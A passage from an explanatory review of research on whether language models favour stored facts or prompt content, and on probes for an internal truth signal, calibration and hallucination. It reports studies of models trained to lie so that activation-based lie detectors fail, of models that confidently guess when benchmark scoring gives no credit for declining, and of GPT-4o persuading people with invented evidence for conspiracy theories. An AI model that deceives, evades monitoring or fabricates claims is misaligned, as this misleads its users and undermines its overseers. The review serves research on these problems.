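When true statements about the capitals of other countries came between the false sentence and the question, models tended to return to the stored answer. The list of correct capitals may make another correct capital the natural continuation, or it may make the false sentence look like a mistake. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

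Wording had the largest effect. After a false statement, Qwen3-14B never chose the stored capital when the prompt continued with a question and a space for the answer, but it chose the stored capital 95% of the time when the prompt continued "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The other large Qwen3 model changed almost as much. The stored facts were the same with both wordings, but "Of course" usually introduces something everybody knows, so the stored fact becomes the expected continuation. A question after a passage looks like a reading exercise.

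This strongly supports the view that output probabilities depend on the kind of text the model is continuing. Researchers who test only one wording may therefore mistake a model's response to the format for reliance on stored knowledge. Other tendencies had many exceptions. Larger models relied more on stored knowledge, partly because small ones had often never learned the fact. In 17 of the 31 models, facts about frequently mentioned countries were harder to override. Post-training made the Qwen3 models more likely to follow the prompt and one version of Ministral less likely.

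### Assistants that have already given an answer

Jeripity Venkata tested five assistants in use in 2026 with 450 questions, such as who directed a certain film. He gave each assistant a single sentence containing a false answer, either before it had said anything or after it had answered the question itself. He also asked 100 of the questions with an instruction telling the assistant to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each assistant adopted the false answer.

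| Model | False sentence shown first | After its own answer | After its own answer, well-known subjects only | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

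The instruction made more difference than anything else. When told to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer every time. When told to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always ignored the same false sentence. So a model that repeats a false claim from its prompt may be treating the question as one about the document, rather than having lost the right answer or come to doubt it. The prompts in the first column of the table didn't indicate whether the user was asking about the film or the text.

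Most of the models became harder to sway after giving their own answer, especially on well-known subjects. He measured how well known a subject was by its Wikipedia page views, as a stand-in for how often the model had seen the fact in training. The first two columns are harder to compare than they look, because in the later version the user also announced that a new source disagreed, which could have prompted some caution on its own. DeepSeek's figure is low partly because about a quarter of its replies gave neither answer.

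Most of the false sentences that Llama rejected at first sight concerned facts it had learned well, but a few were absurd for other reasons. One named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. Another named a film-maker who had been dead for decades as the director of *Breaking Bad*, a television series that began in 2008. A model could reject these without having learned the right answer, if it used what it had learned about dates. That would be like using weather reports to reject a claim about the Earth's orbit. Jeripity Venkata found these cases by reading through the sentences afterwards and did not test this explanation.

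Earlier studies found that when several passages in a prompt disagree, models tend to follow the one that matches their stored answer. The number of passages also matters. In 2022, Chen and colleagues gave models 50 to 100 passages, and the models relied on their stored answer less than 4% of the time. Many documents with the same error could therefore lead a model to answer wrongly even when its stored answer is correct.

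### Whether models give way at the right times

Jeripity Venkata tested whether models, like sensible readers, change their answers more readily when the first answer was a guess. In this version of the experiment, the user reminded the model of its earlier answer and gave the false sentence in the same message. Llama accepted the false answer on 83.0% of the questions it had originally got wrong and 56.6% of those it had got right. The other four models showed no reliable difference. GPT-5.5, for example, accepted the false answer about 98% of the time in both cases.

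This is a weak test of the three commercial models, because they accepted nearly everything and any difference would be hard to detect. They kept their stored answers more often in the two-message version, and most of all on well-known subjects, where those answers are presumably most often right. Familiarity may therefore be a rough guide to accuracy, but it would fail on a popular misconception. A model trained on thousands of repetitions of claim A about the seasons would keep that answer despite a correct passage, for the same reason that it keeps its answer about who directed *The Dark Knight*.

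The design rewards a model for ignoring the new sentence, because that sentence is always false. A model that always ignored new text would score perfectly but still name Argentina as football world champions (an example from *Memory vs. Context?*), although Spain beat them in the 2026 final.

### Reading a warning and learning from one

Models are much better at using a denial in the prompt than one in a training document. Negation Neglect reports a belief rate of 15.3% when the documents with warnings were in the prompt, compared with 88.6% after training on them. Larger Pythia models were better at using denials in the prompt. Changing "is London" to "is not London" made almost no difference to a model with 160 million parameters, but it cut the share of false answers by 42 percentage points in the largest model, which has 12 billion.

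The two routes pose different tasks. When the warning is in the prompt along with the claim, the model can apply what it has learned about how people use such warnings. After training, the model gets the question without the warning and can rely only on how the documents changed its parameters. The penalty did not require the warning to affect what the model learned about the claim.

A similar difference appears when claims carry no warning. Slocum and colleagues compared their trained models with one given a false claim in its system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation. They used the most convincing of 20 system prompts written by another model. The prompted model applied the false claim in its tasks about as widely as the trained models. But it often went back to the truth when the researchers told it to answer from common sense or had another model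 argue with it.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a further sign that prompted claims stay separate from stored ones. When Qwen3-8B went along with a false claim in its system prompt, it almost always mentioned the claim's source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" also appeared in a readout of its intermediate activations. Both happened less in a copy of the model that was trained on documents about the claim and stated it as its own knowledge.

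They then removed much of this separation. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false claims, placing each claim in a marked part of the prompt before the documents about it. When they later put new false claims in the same place, the model treated these as its own knowledge on simple questions 65% of the time after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% before training. The new claims came from the same generator as the training ones, which probably helped, and the model gave them up under challenge more easily than a model trained on a single claim gave up that claim. Still, the result shows that a model's caution about its prompt is learned and that further training can undo it.

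The opposite failure, in which a warning in the training text has too little effect, may already occur outside the laboratory. When a journal retracts a scientific paper, it usually leaves the text unchanged and adds a notice at the top, much like the format that failed in the Negation Neglect experiments. In rough early tests, the same researchers found models that identified a paper as retracted when asked about the study but repeated its findings when asked about the subject. Someone who asks about a treatment without knowing that the study exists would therefore get a wrong answer. The training data may also have included copies from before the retraction, so the notice may not be the cause.

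## Whether models hold an internal signal of truth apart from expectation

If a model identifies a paper as retracted in one conversation and repeats its findings in another, neither answer alone shows everything the model has stored. Researchers look for the rest in the model's activations. A signal there that followed the facts even when the expected text was false would refute the claim that nothing inside a model tracks truth.

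### How a probe finds a truth direction

Researchers usually look for an internal signal of truth with a simple classifier, called a probe. To train one, they collect statements already known to be true or false, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". They run each statement through the model and record the activations at one layer, often at the full stop, when the model has processed the whole sentence. The activations for each statement form a list of several thousand numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. If true statements lie towards one side of that space and false ones towards the other, the direction from the false side to the true side is a truth direction.

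The simplest way to find the direction is to subtract the average of the false statements from the average of the true ones. Suppose each statement had only two numbers, and true statements averaged (3, 1) and false ones (1, 2). The truth direction would be (2, −1), and the midpoint between the groups would be (2, 1.5). A new statement at (2.5, 1) differs from the midpoint by (0.5, −0.5). Multiplying this difference by the direction, number by number, and adding the results gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The result is positive, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

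A probe learns whatever separates the true examples from the false ones. If all the true examples are also things people often say, a direction for "people often say this" will separate the two groups just as well.

### A search without labels

Another drawback of labels is that the people who supply them can be wrong. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a truth direction without using labels. They relied on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false.

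They turned each yes-no question into a contrast pair, one text answering "Yes" and the other "No". The two texts always differ in their last word, so the researchers subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for the "No" texts. They then trained a probe to assign each text a probability of being true. With *p*⁺ for the "Yes" text and *p*⁻ for the "No" text, the loss for one question is

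$$L=\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term penalises a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would minimise this term, so the second term penalises a probe when neither probability is close to zero. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives 0.5 and 0.5 has a loss of 0.25.

The loss does not determine which of the probe's two answers means "true", because a probe with all its answers reversed can fit equally well. Burns and colleagues therefore scored each probe by whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy. The probes averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels.

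The most relevant test in "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, which should make another wrong answer the expected continuation. Most of the models were unaffected. The accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of a probe trained on its activations went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The right answer could still be read from the activations when the model's output was more often wrong. However, the question sets included the sentiment of film reviews and the topics of news articles, so the right answer was often the correct label for a text rather than a fact about the world.

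### Probes that failed on "not"

Negating a statement can reverse other properties besides its truth, such as whether most people believe it. If most people believe that penguins can't fly, they reject the statement "Penguins can fly". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, cite a proof by Farquhar and colleagues that any probe of the kind Burns and colleagues trained has an arbitrary counterpart with exactly the same loss, so a low loss can't show that the probe has found truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds that subtracting the averages removes only the most prominent difference between the two texts, and the next most prominent may not be the knowledge the researcher wants.

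Probes trained with labels were also unreliable, particularly on negated sentences. Azaria and Mitchell reported high accuracy for such probes in 2023, but their statements contained no negations. In *Still No Lie Detector*, Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". By their later account, accuracy on common facts dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the level of guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. The probes may have detected that "Paris" and "France" belong together, which is a good sign of truth only in sentences without "not".

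### Truth and probable text

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used negation to test whether a truth direction is just a direction for probable text. They tested three sizes of Llama 2 on simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the relative sizes of numbers. The model tended to give true statements about cities a higher probability than false ones (a correlation of 0.85), but when the statements were negated, it tended to give the true ones a lower probability (−0.63). For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" the highest probability of any country, because the two names so often occur together.

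They also trained probes on text that stated no facts, half of it ending in a likely word and half in an unlikely one. These probes classified statements well where the probable ones were true, but did worse than chance where the probable ones were false. Probes trained on true and false statements generalised much better, especially in larger models. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, a probe trained only on number comparisons classified the Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy.

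Marks and Tegmark tested whether the models used the direction by altering a statement's activations while the model read it, then asking the model to label the statement true or false. Shifting the activations of false statements along the direction found from plain and negated sentences about cities moved the 13-billion-parameter model 85% of the way to treating them as true, and the opposite shift moved it 97% of the way to treating true statements as false. The direction for probable text also worked surprisingly well for steering (70% and 54%), even though it classified statements poorly. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why it steered the model so well. Successfully steering a model along a direction therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents truth.

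The negation test is good evidence against the simplest form of the expectation view, which holds that the activations record only how likely the words are. But a signal that recorded what most authors accept would pass the test as easily as one that recorded the truth. For example, although "Paris is not in France" contains a likely sequence of words, almost every relevant text implies that it is false. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot separate truth from "commonly believed".

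### Four properties that usually coincide

A probe might also have detected what the current speaker believes, or which answer the situation calls for. When an assistant answers ordinary questions, all of these usually match the truth. The table shows how a probe for each property should score a true claim in three situations where the properties differ, assuming the ordinary assistant knows the truth and states it.

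| What the probe may have found | A truth that most text denies, put to an ordinary assistant | The roundness of the Earth, while the model plays a flat-earther | The roundness of the Earth, after an instruction to answer wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | High | High | High |
| Whether people commonly say it | Low | High | High |
| Whether the current speaker believes it | High | Low | High |
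| Whether it is the answer to give | High | Low | Low |

Most recent work concerns roles and instructions, or more generally the effect of whatever comes before the claim.

### How a preceding sentence moves the signal

A probe for truth should be somewhat sensitive to context. Whether "The children are wet" is true depends on which children, so a sentence saying that four children are playing in water should make it more likely. Schouten and colleagues tested this with pairs of a premise and a hypothesis. They trained probes on two open models, Llama 2 and OLMo, and measured how the probes' score for the hypothesis changed when a premise came before it.

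In one test, a probe trained on answers to school science questions scored hypotheses with and without premises before them. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the average score for a hypothesis was 0.49 without a premise, 0.71 after supporting premises and 0.31 after contradicting ones. The probe's scores therefore depended on what the preceding text implied, although its training examples contained no premises.

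But irrelevant text also changed the score, even though it should not affect a belief about, for example, the length of December days in New York. Replacing the premise with random characters typically changed the score by about two-thirds as much as the real premise did, and replacing it with an unrelated premise changed it by about four-fifths as much. Training the probe on examples with premises reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

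Schouten and colleagues also asked whether a model relies on what the premise says or on its own assessment of it. The later layers of an instruction-tuned OLMo were more sensitive than those of the base model to whether the text affirmed or denied the premise, which suggests that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat the preceding text as true. When they shifted the larger Llama 2's representation of a premise towards "false" along the truth direction, the scores of hypotheses that followed from the premise fell by up to about ten percentage points, while the scores of hypotheses it contradicted rose. The model therefore seems to use information along this direction when it draws inferences.

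### A conversation that reverses the signal

These tests used a sentence or two of context. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked the signal over whole conversations, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained open model from Google.

Their material was yes-no questions, with "yes" correct for half of them and "no" for the other half. They gave the model each question with each answer already filled in and recorded the activations at the answer word. This let them see how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They summarised the results in a margin score, which adds up, over all questions *q*, the probe's score φ for the right answer *a*⁺ minus its score for the wrong answer *a*⁻:

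$$\text{margin}=\sum_{q}\left[\phi(q,a^+)-\phi(q,a^-)\right]$$

A question adds 3 to the margin if the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, and subtracts 3 if the scores are reversed. Balancing the questions prevents a simple preference for "yes" from counting as knowledge, because the preference would add to the margin on half of the questions and subtract the same amount on the other half.

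In the first test, the researchers told the model in a short prompt that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer every question wrongly. They then gave two examples, one of which said that the Fortune 500 companies are all based in Antarctica. The model's accuracy on general facts dropped from 99.0% to 11.8%, and the margin turned negative. The probe, which they had trained on questions with nothing before them, now scored false answers as more factual than true ones, so it was apparently detecting something closer to "the answer to give" than to truth.

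They therefore trained a stricter probe on the same kind of question with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling the actually correct answer as factual. A direction that only tracked which answer the prompt called for would fail on half of these examples. The researchers used this probe in the main experiments.

One conversation, from earlier published work, was about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually declared itself a god. The margin for general science questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations. The margin for questions about the conversation's topic became negative, so the stricter probe also scored the wrong answers as factual. The model's own answers changed similarly. Its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% before that conversation to 0% afterwards, while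 its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99.0% to 95.0%.

The consciousness questions are a less clear case of falsehood, because the researchers counted "no" as the factual answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), and philosophers dispute that answer. The researchers included the chakra conversation partly because its right answers are less ambiguous.

The researchers had replayed both conversations from scripts, as if Gemma had written them. When they held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the result was similar. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the signal switched back and forth with the speaker. When they extended the chakra script with an exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the margin partly recovered but stayed below zero.

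Openly fictional text had a much weaker effect. The signal hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the Sun. It changed somewhat more after a story about a language model becoming conscious, but still far less than in the conversations. So the subject matter alone doesn't explain the reversal. It seems to matter whether the text presents the model as the speaker who holds the view.

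The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and nearly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. The researchers repeated the experiment with Burns and colleagues' method, which trains probes without labels. They kept the 70 of 100 probes that classified general facts with at least 90% accuracy when nothing came before the question. After a long conversation, these probes often did worse than chance even on general facts.

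Lampinen and his co-authors think the best explanation is that the model is playing a role. A model that plays a spiritual teacher has to keep track of what the teacher believes, much as a model playing a dishonest car dealer could use a record of the car's real mileage. On this reading, the direction represents what is true according to the character who is speaking.

That is a plausible account of a surprising result, but the experiment covers few conversations. The researchers also recorded the activations after the answer had appeared, so they could not show that the model used the signal to choose an answer. In a separate experiment, steering with a direction taken from just before the answer pushed the model towards "yes" on the chakra questions when they were asked alone and towards "no" when they followed the conversation. A reversal along one direction also doesn't rule out another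 pattern in the activations that still represents the assistant's usual view while the model plays the teacher.

### Probes that have to survive a role

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for such a pattern. They had three models, including Gemma 3 27B, answer questions both as an ordinary assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject established facts, among them a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. About 100 questions went with each character. A probe could cheat on this material by detecting which character the prompt described, so the researchers also placed the assistant's true answers after the character's prompt. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed, particularly in this version.

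They then built three tests to find out what the earlier probes had been detecting:

- In one, a scoring rule in the prompt rewarded wrong answers, which made a wrong answer the more likely text.
- In another, the prompt described a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13 but may or may not say so.
- The third asked for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The right answer came in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one in the required form, "[11]".

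Every earlier probe failed at least one of these tests. Some tracked how likely the answer was, for example, and others tracked whether it followed instructions. The researchers then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the right answer conflicted with an instruction. The new probe passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best when the models were playing characters.

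This suggests that a model playing a flat-earther still carries information about what the assistant would normally say, but it does not show that the model uses that information while playing the role. The characters came from brief prompts and gave one-sentence answers, so the new probe might fail after a long conversation like the one about chakras.

Training can hide a model's view more effectively than a prompt can. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. He checked the hidden beliefs against the models' written reasoning and their behaviour on other tasks. On 31 open models that were only told or tempted to lie by a prompt, detectors worked better on more capable models. On the trained models, every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse. Another language model that read the written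 reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing gives 0.5), partly because Cooney had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

### Four standards for belief

Whether any of these signals counts as a belief depends on the standards a belief must meet. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A signal can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

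The signal is accurate if it is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer. Like Davidson's principle of charity, this standard applies first to obvious matters and only later to topics such as monetary policy. Several probes meet it on simple facts. But accuracy is easy to test only on settled questions, where the truth matches what scientists accept and what anyone can look up.

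A coherent truth signal has opposite values for a statement and its negation, and the same value for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". It should also work for combinations of statements. The early probes failed badly on these tests. Training on negated statements helped, but the effect of random characters on Llama 2 shows that the signal can still change when nothing relevant to a statement's truth has changed.

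A uniform truth signal works the same way across subjects, so a researcher who finds it using statements about cities can use it for statements about medicine. The evidence that models have such a signal is mixed. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", while in the largest model they separated in the same direction. The reversals in Gemma are a different kind of failure because they occur on the same questions at different times. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be within a conversation, but suggest that some should survive new information. A script in which the model calls itself a god contains no new evidence about chakras, so it doesn't justify a change in the model's beliefs about them.

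A model uses the signal, in the sense required for belief, if the signal helps determine its output in the way a belief would. The interventions by Marks and Tegmark and by Schouten and colleagues are evidence that models do this, at least when labelling statements and drawing simple inferences. A full test would be harder because the same true belief can lead to very different outputs. For example, knowing the facts helps a model deceive as well as answer honestly.

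By these standards, large models have something belief-like about simple facts in short, neutral prompts. The case for this is much weaker in long conversations and in models that have learned not to reveal information they encode.

### Claims on which most text is wrong

None of these probe studies was designed to test true claims that most text contradicts. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial statements, and von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. Those choices suit a test of whether a model contradicts itself, but they leave truth and popular opinion in agreement. Joshi and colleagues came closer by applying a probe to TruthfulQA, but the probe predicted whether the model's upcoming answer would be truthful, and the benchmark does not establish which answers are rare in the training text.

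The coherence standard suggests a way to test whether a signal combines the evidence or records only the most common answer to each question. A signal that records only the most common answers will mark as true the claim that summer is warmer because the Earth is nearer the Sun. It will also mark as true the reports that January is hot in Australia and cold in Canada, which conflict with that claim. On disputed questions, such a signal should contradict itself more often than one that had combined the evidence. The test can't distinguish the two on settled questions, because the majority is right about all of them and its answers are consistent.

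Researchers could also run the proposed City 50337 test on an open model, where most documents name Madrid but the distances point to Paris. They would train a probe on the model using unrelated facts, then compare its scores for "The city is Madrid" and "The city is Paris". A higher score for Madrid would be hard to interpret, because the model might have failed to combine the distances. If Paris scored higher, that would be strong evidence of a signal that does not simply reflect document counts.

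### Whether a belief has to aim at truth

Even that result might not show that a base model has beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that a state is a belief because of its standard of correctness. If someone wrongly believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant, his belief is defective simply because it is false, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. Falsity would not be a defect if he were only imagining it.

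Hofweber and colleagues apply this to a model trained only to predict text. Its internal states work properly if they help to predict the text, even if they represent the world falsely. Such states might be accurate, and might even form a model of the world, but they would not be beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues also see no reason to require a base model to be consistent, because the text it learns to predict contradicts itself.

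This requirement is stricter than the four standards, and it's not obvious that human beliefs meet it any more easily. If brain states that natural selection kept for their usefulness can have truth as their standard, because they helped by being true, then a state that training preserved because it was true might too. Hofweber and colleagues would have to explain why usefulness for prediction rules this out when usefulness for survival does not. Their conclusion concerns what a state is for, so it doesn't contradict evidence that the state tracks truth.

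Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a claim, for models that do have beliefs, using the output instead of the activations. One asks the model whether the claim is true, adds up the probabilities of all the ways of saying yes, and divides by the total for yes and no together. If the "yes" answers have a probability of 0.36, the "no" answers 0.14 and evasive replies the rest, the strength of belief is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. A base model that matched the frequencies in the hundred documents about the seasons could produce exactly this figure for claim A, so the measure would only reflect the expected text there. Hofweber and colleagues accept that it also fails for a model that can lie.

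They argue that a model can acquire beliefs if its developers select its training text for truth, connect it to a camera, or reward it for truthful answers. They admit that the connection to truth may be looser than this suggests, because human raters reward answers they believe are true.

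## Whether feedback from outside the text changes the answer

Human raters can reward a model only for what looks true to them. If most raters think that the Earth is nearer the Sun in summer, their ratings push the model towards that claim, just as forum posts do. A program that checks a sum gives the same result regardless of what the raters think or the corpus contains. Developers use both kinds of reward in post-training, but only the program's check can correct an error that nearly everyone makes.

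### Ratings and checks

To use human ratings, developers usually ask people which of two answers is better, then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. Post-training favours answers that the reward model scores highly, even if the reasons for the score are unrelated to truth. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, gave plain statements a score of 4.03, statements with added assurances of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often favour confident answers whether or not they are correct, as summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026). Ratings can also teach a model to agree with the user, a tendency called sycophancy.

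Training on checked answers can raise the probability of a correct answer that most documents get wrong. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) describes a typical set-up, in which a model attempts mathematical problems and earns a reward only if its final answer is right. A base model that matched the hundred documents on 68 + 57, where 60 writers forgot to carry, would give 125 a probability of 0.40. If the reward for 125 is 3β higher than the reward for the wrong answer, where β controls how close the new model stays to the base model, training would ideally raise that probability to 0.93.

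People still write the problems and the answer keys, but anyone can find a mistake in the key to a sum by doing the sum again. A computer checks code by running it, so a crash counts against a program even if every programmer expected it to work. A program can still pass all its tests and fail on a case that nobody included, and a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning. A check also can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces.

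For many contested claims, no such check exists. A developer can put the cause of the seasons in an answer key, but the key then records what astronomers have concluded. A key that geologists wrote in 1930 would have marked continental drift as wrong. Forecasts are easier to check, because the temperature in Sydney next January won't depend on anyone's opinion. Checking a claim about the cause of ulcers requires a drug trial, which can take years. Training on mathematics with checked answers might teach a model habits that help with such questions, like going over its own work, but it doesn't reward the model for answering those questions correctly.

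### What post-training does to confidence

A model that can't tell which of two claims is true could still be useful if its confidence matched its chance of being right. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly et al., 2022) tested this on Anthropic's base models, with up to 52 billion parameters. When the models chose between lettered answers, the probabilities they gave each letter matched how often that answer was correct, and larger models were better calibrated. This held even on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, where larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones once they could see the options.

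Replacing one option with "none of the above" made the models less accurate and less well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues also had the models judge answers they had written themselves, which was harder, partly because models tend to find their own answers plausible. The researchers judged correctness by "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". So the study shows that a model can estimate how often it agrees with accepted answers, which is not quite the same as estimating how often it is right.

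Models trained on human ratings looked poorly calibrated, but adjusting the temperature largely fixed this on several tests. For example, post-training might sharpen probabilities of 0.70 and 0.30 into 0.84 and 0.16, and a temperature of 2 would restore the original values. If the same temperature works across many questions, post-training has exaggerated the model's confidence without erasing the difference between answers that are more and less likely to be correct.

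OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) shows, in plots that Kalai and colleagues reproduce, that GPT-4's probabilities were a good guide to its accuracy before reinforcement learning and a worse one afterwards. Yet the same stage of training made the model more truthful. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4* announcement, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but the gap became large after training on human ratings. The raters presumably did not share some misconceptions that are common in text, such as the superstition about broken mirrors, so their ratings corrected those errors.

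Later work has tried to identify which part of post-training harms calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and a version trained to imitate good answers were better calibrated than a version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The paper's explanation is that imitation training uses the cross-entropy loss, which rewards accurate probabilities, whereas preference training does not.

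Training on checked answers doesn't solve this problem. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that models became more confident, and their overconfidence got worse, during training on mathematics with checked answers. Rewarding only correctness doesn't train models to report doubt, because a right answer gets the same reward whether the model was 55% or 99% sure of it.

Researchers often measure the mismatch with expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident on a set of questions and gets 70% of them right, the gap is 20 percentage points. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reports an error of 21.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Using a small base model to correct GPT-4o's confidence reduced the error to 7.0%.

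However, *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that Qwen3 models of several sizes were better calibrated after post-training than before, so the damage is common but not inevitable. Developers can also train against it. *CALIBER* (2026), for example, adds a reward for accurate confidence to the reward for correct answers. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), extra training before the reward stage raised one method's correlation between confidence and accuracy from 0.62 to 0.98 in mathematics, but only from 0.55 to 0.64 in general reasoning.

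A model that is well calibrated on average could still be confidently wrong about every popular misconception, if those questions were a small part of the test and the model was slightly too cautious on the other questions.

### Generating a statement and judging it

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues explain both why base models invent things and why assistants continue to. They start with a classification task in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task. It classifies a statement as valid if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold, and as an error otherwise. They prove that a model which classifies badly must also generate errors:

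$$\text{rate of generated errors}\;\ge\;2\times\text{rate of misclassification}-\frac{\text{valid answers}}{\text{possible errors}}-\text{miscalibration}$$

For a person whose birthday the model has never seen, there is one right date and 364 wrong ones, and the threshold is 1/364. The model spreads its probability evenly, so each date gets 1/365. This is just below the threshold, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the classification examples, so the model misclassifies half of them. The bound is 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, and a model that picks a date at random is wrong 99.7% of the time.

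This extends the 2024 theorem on calibrated predictors to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". Like that theorem, it assumes the training text contains no errors. *Innovation* points out that in the earlier framework a fact is anything the documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia makes an error only if it states something absent from Wikipedia. By that definition, the false explanation of the seasons would be a fact, because 72 of the hundred documents contain it.

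### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models discourages this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a wrong answer instead costs *L* points, a model whose best answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

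$$p-(1-p)L$$

by giving it, and zero by declining. Answering is worthwhile only if *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). The table applies this to a model that is 30% confident.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering at 30% confidence | Confidence needed to make answering worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | Anything above 0% |
| 1 point | −0.40 | 50% |
| 3 points | −1.80 | 75% |
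| 9 points | −6.00 | 90% |

A model that would be wrong 70% of the time still scores higher on average by answering than by declining if wrong answers carry no penalty. Declining becomes the better choice when each wrong answer loses a point. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave only partial credit.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong. It still scores slightly higher on accuracy alone than GPT-5-mini, which makes far fewer errors because it often declines to answer.

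They also tried a remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and correct answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for errors, the remedy improved the score at every penalty. But like any test that compares repeated answers, it wouldn't catch a popular misconception that the model has learned.

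Kalai and colleagues report that, without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was equivalent to three or nine points. The models would have scored higher by declining every question, and their instructions stated the scoring. It is therefore unlikely that models guess only because their instructions omit the penalty for errors. The result doesn't show that the models learned to guess because of benchmarks, since reward models that favour confident answers could have the same effect.

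### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

An assistant may also make false claims because someone has asked it to. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of. The researchers told the model to argue either for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The table shows the results of the first three studies, which all used versions of GPT-4o.

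| Version and instructions | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for | False claims, arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, allowed to invent evidence | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, allowed to invent evidence | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

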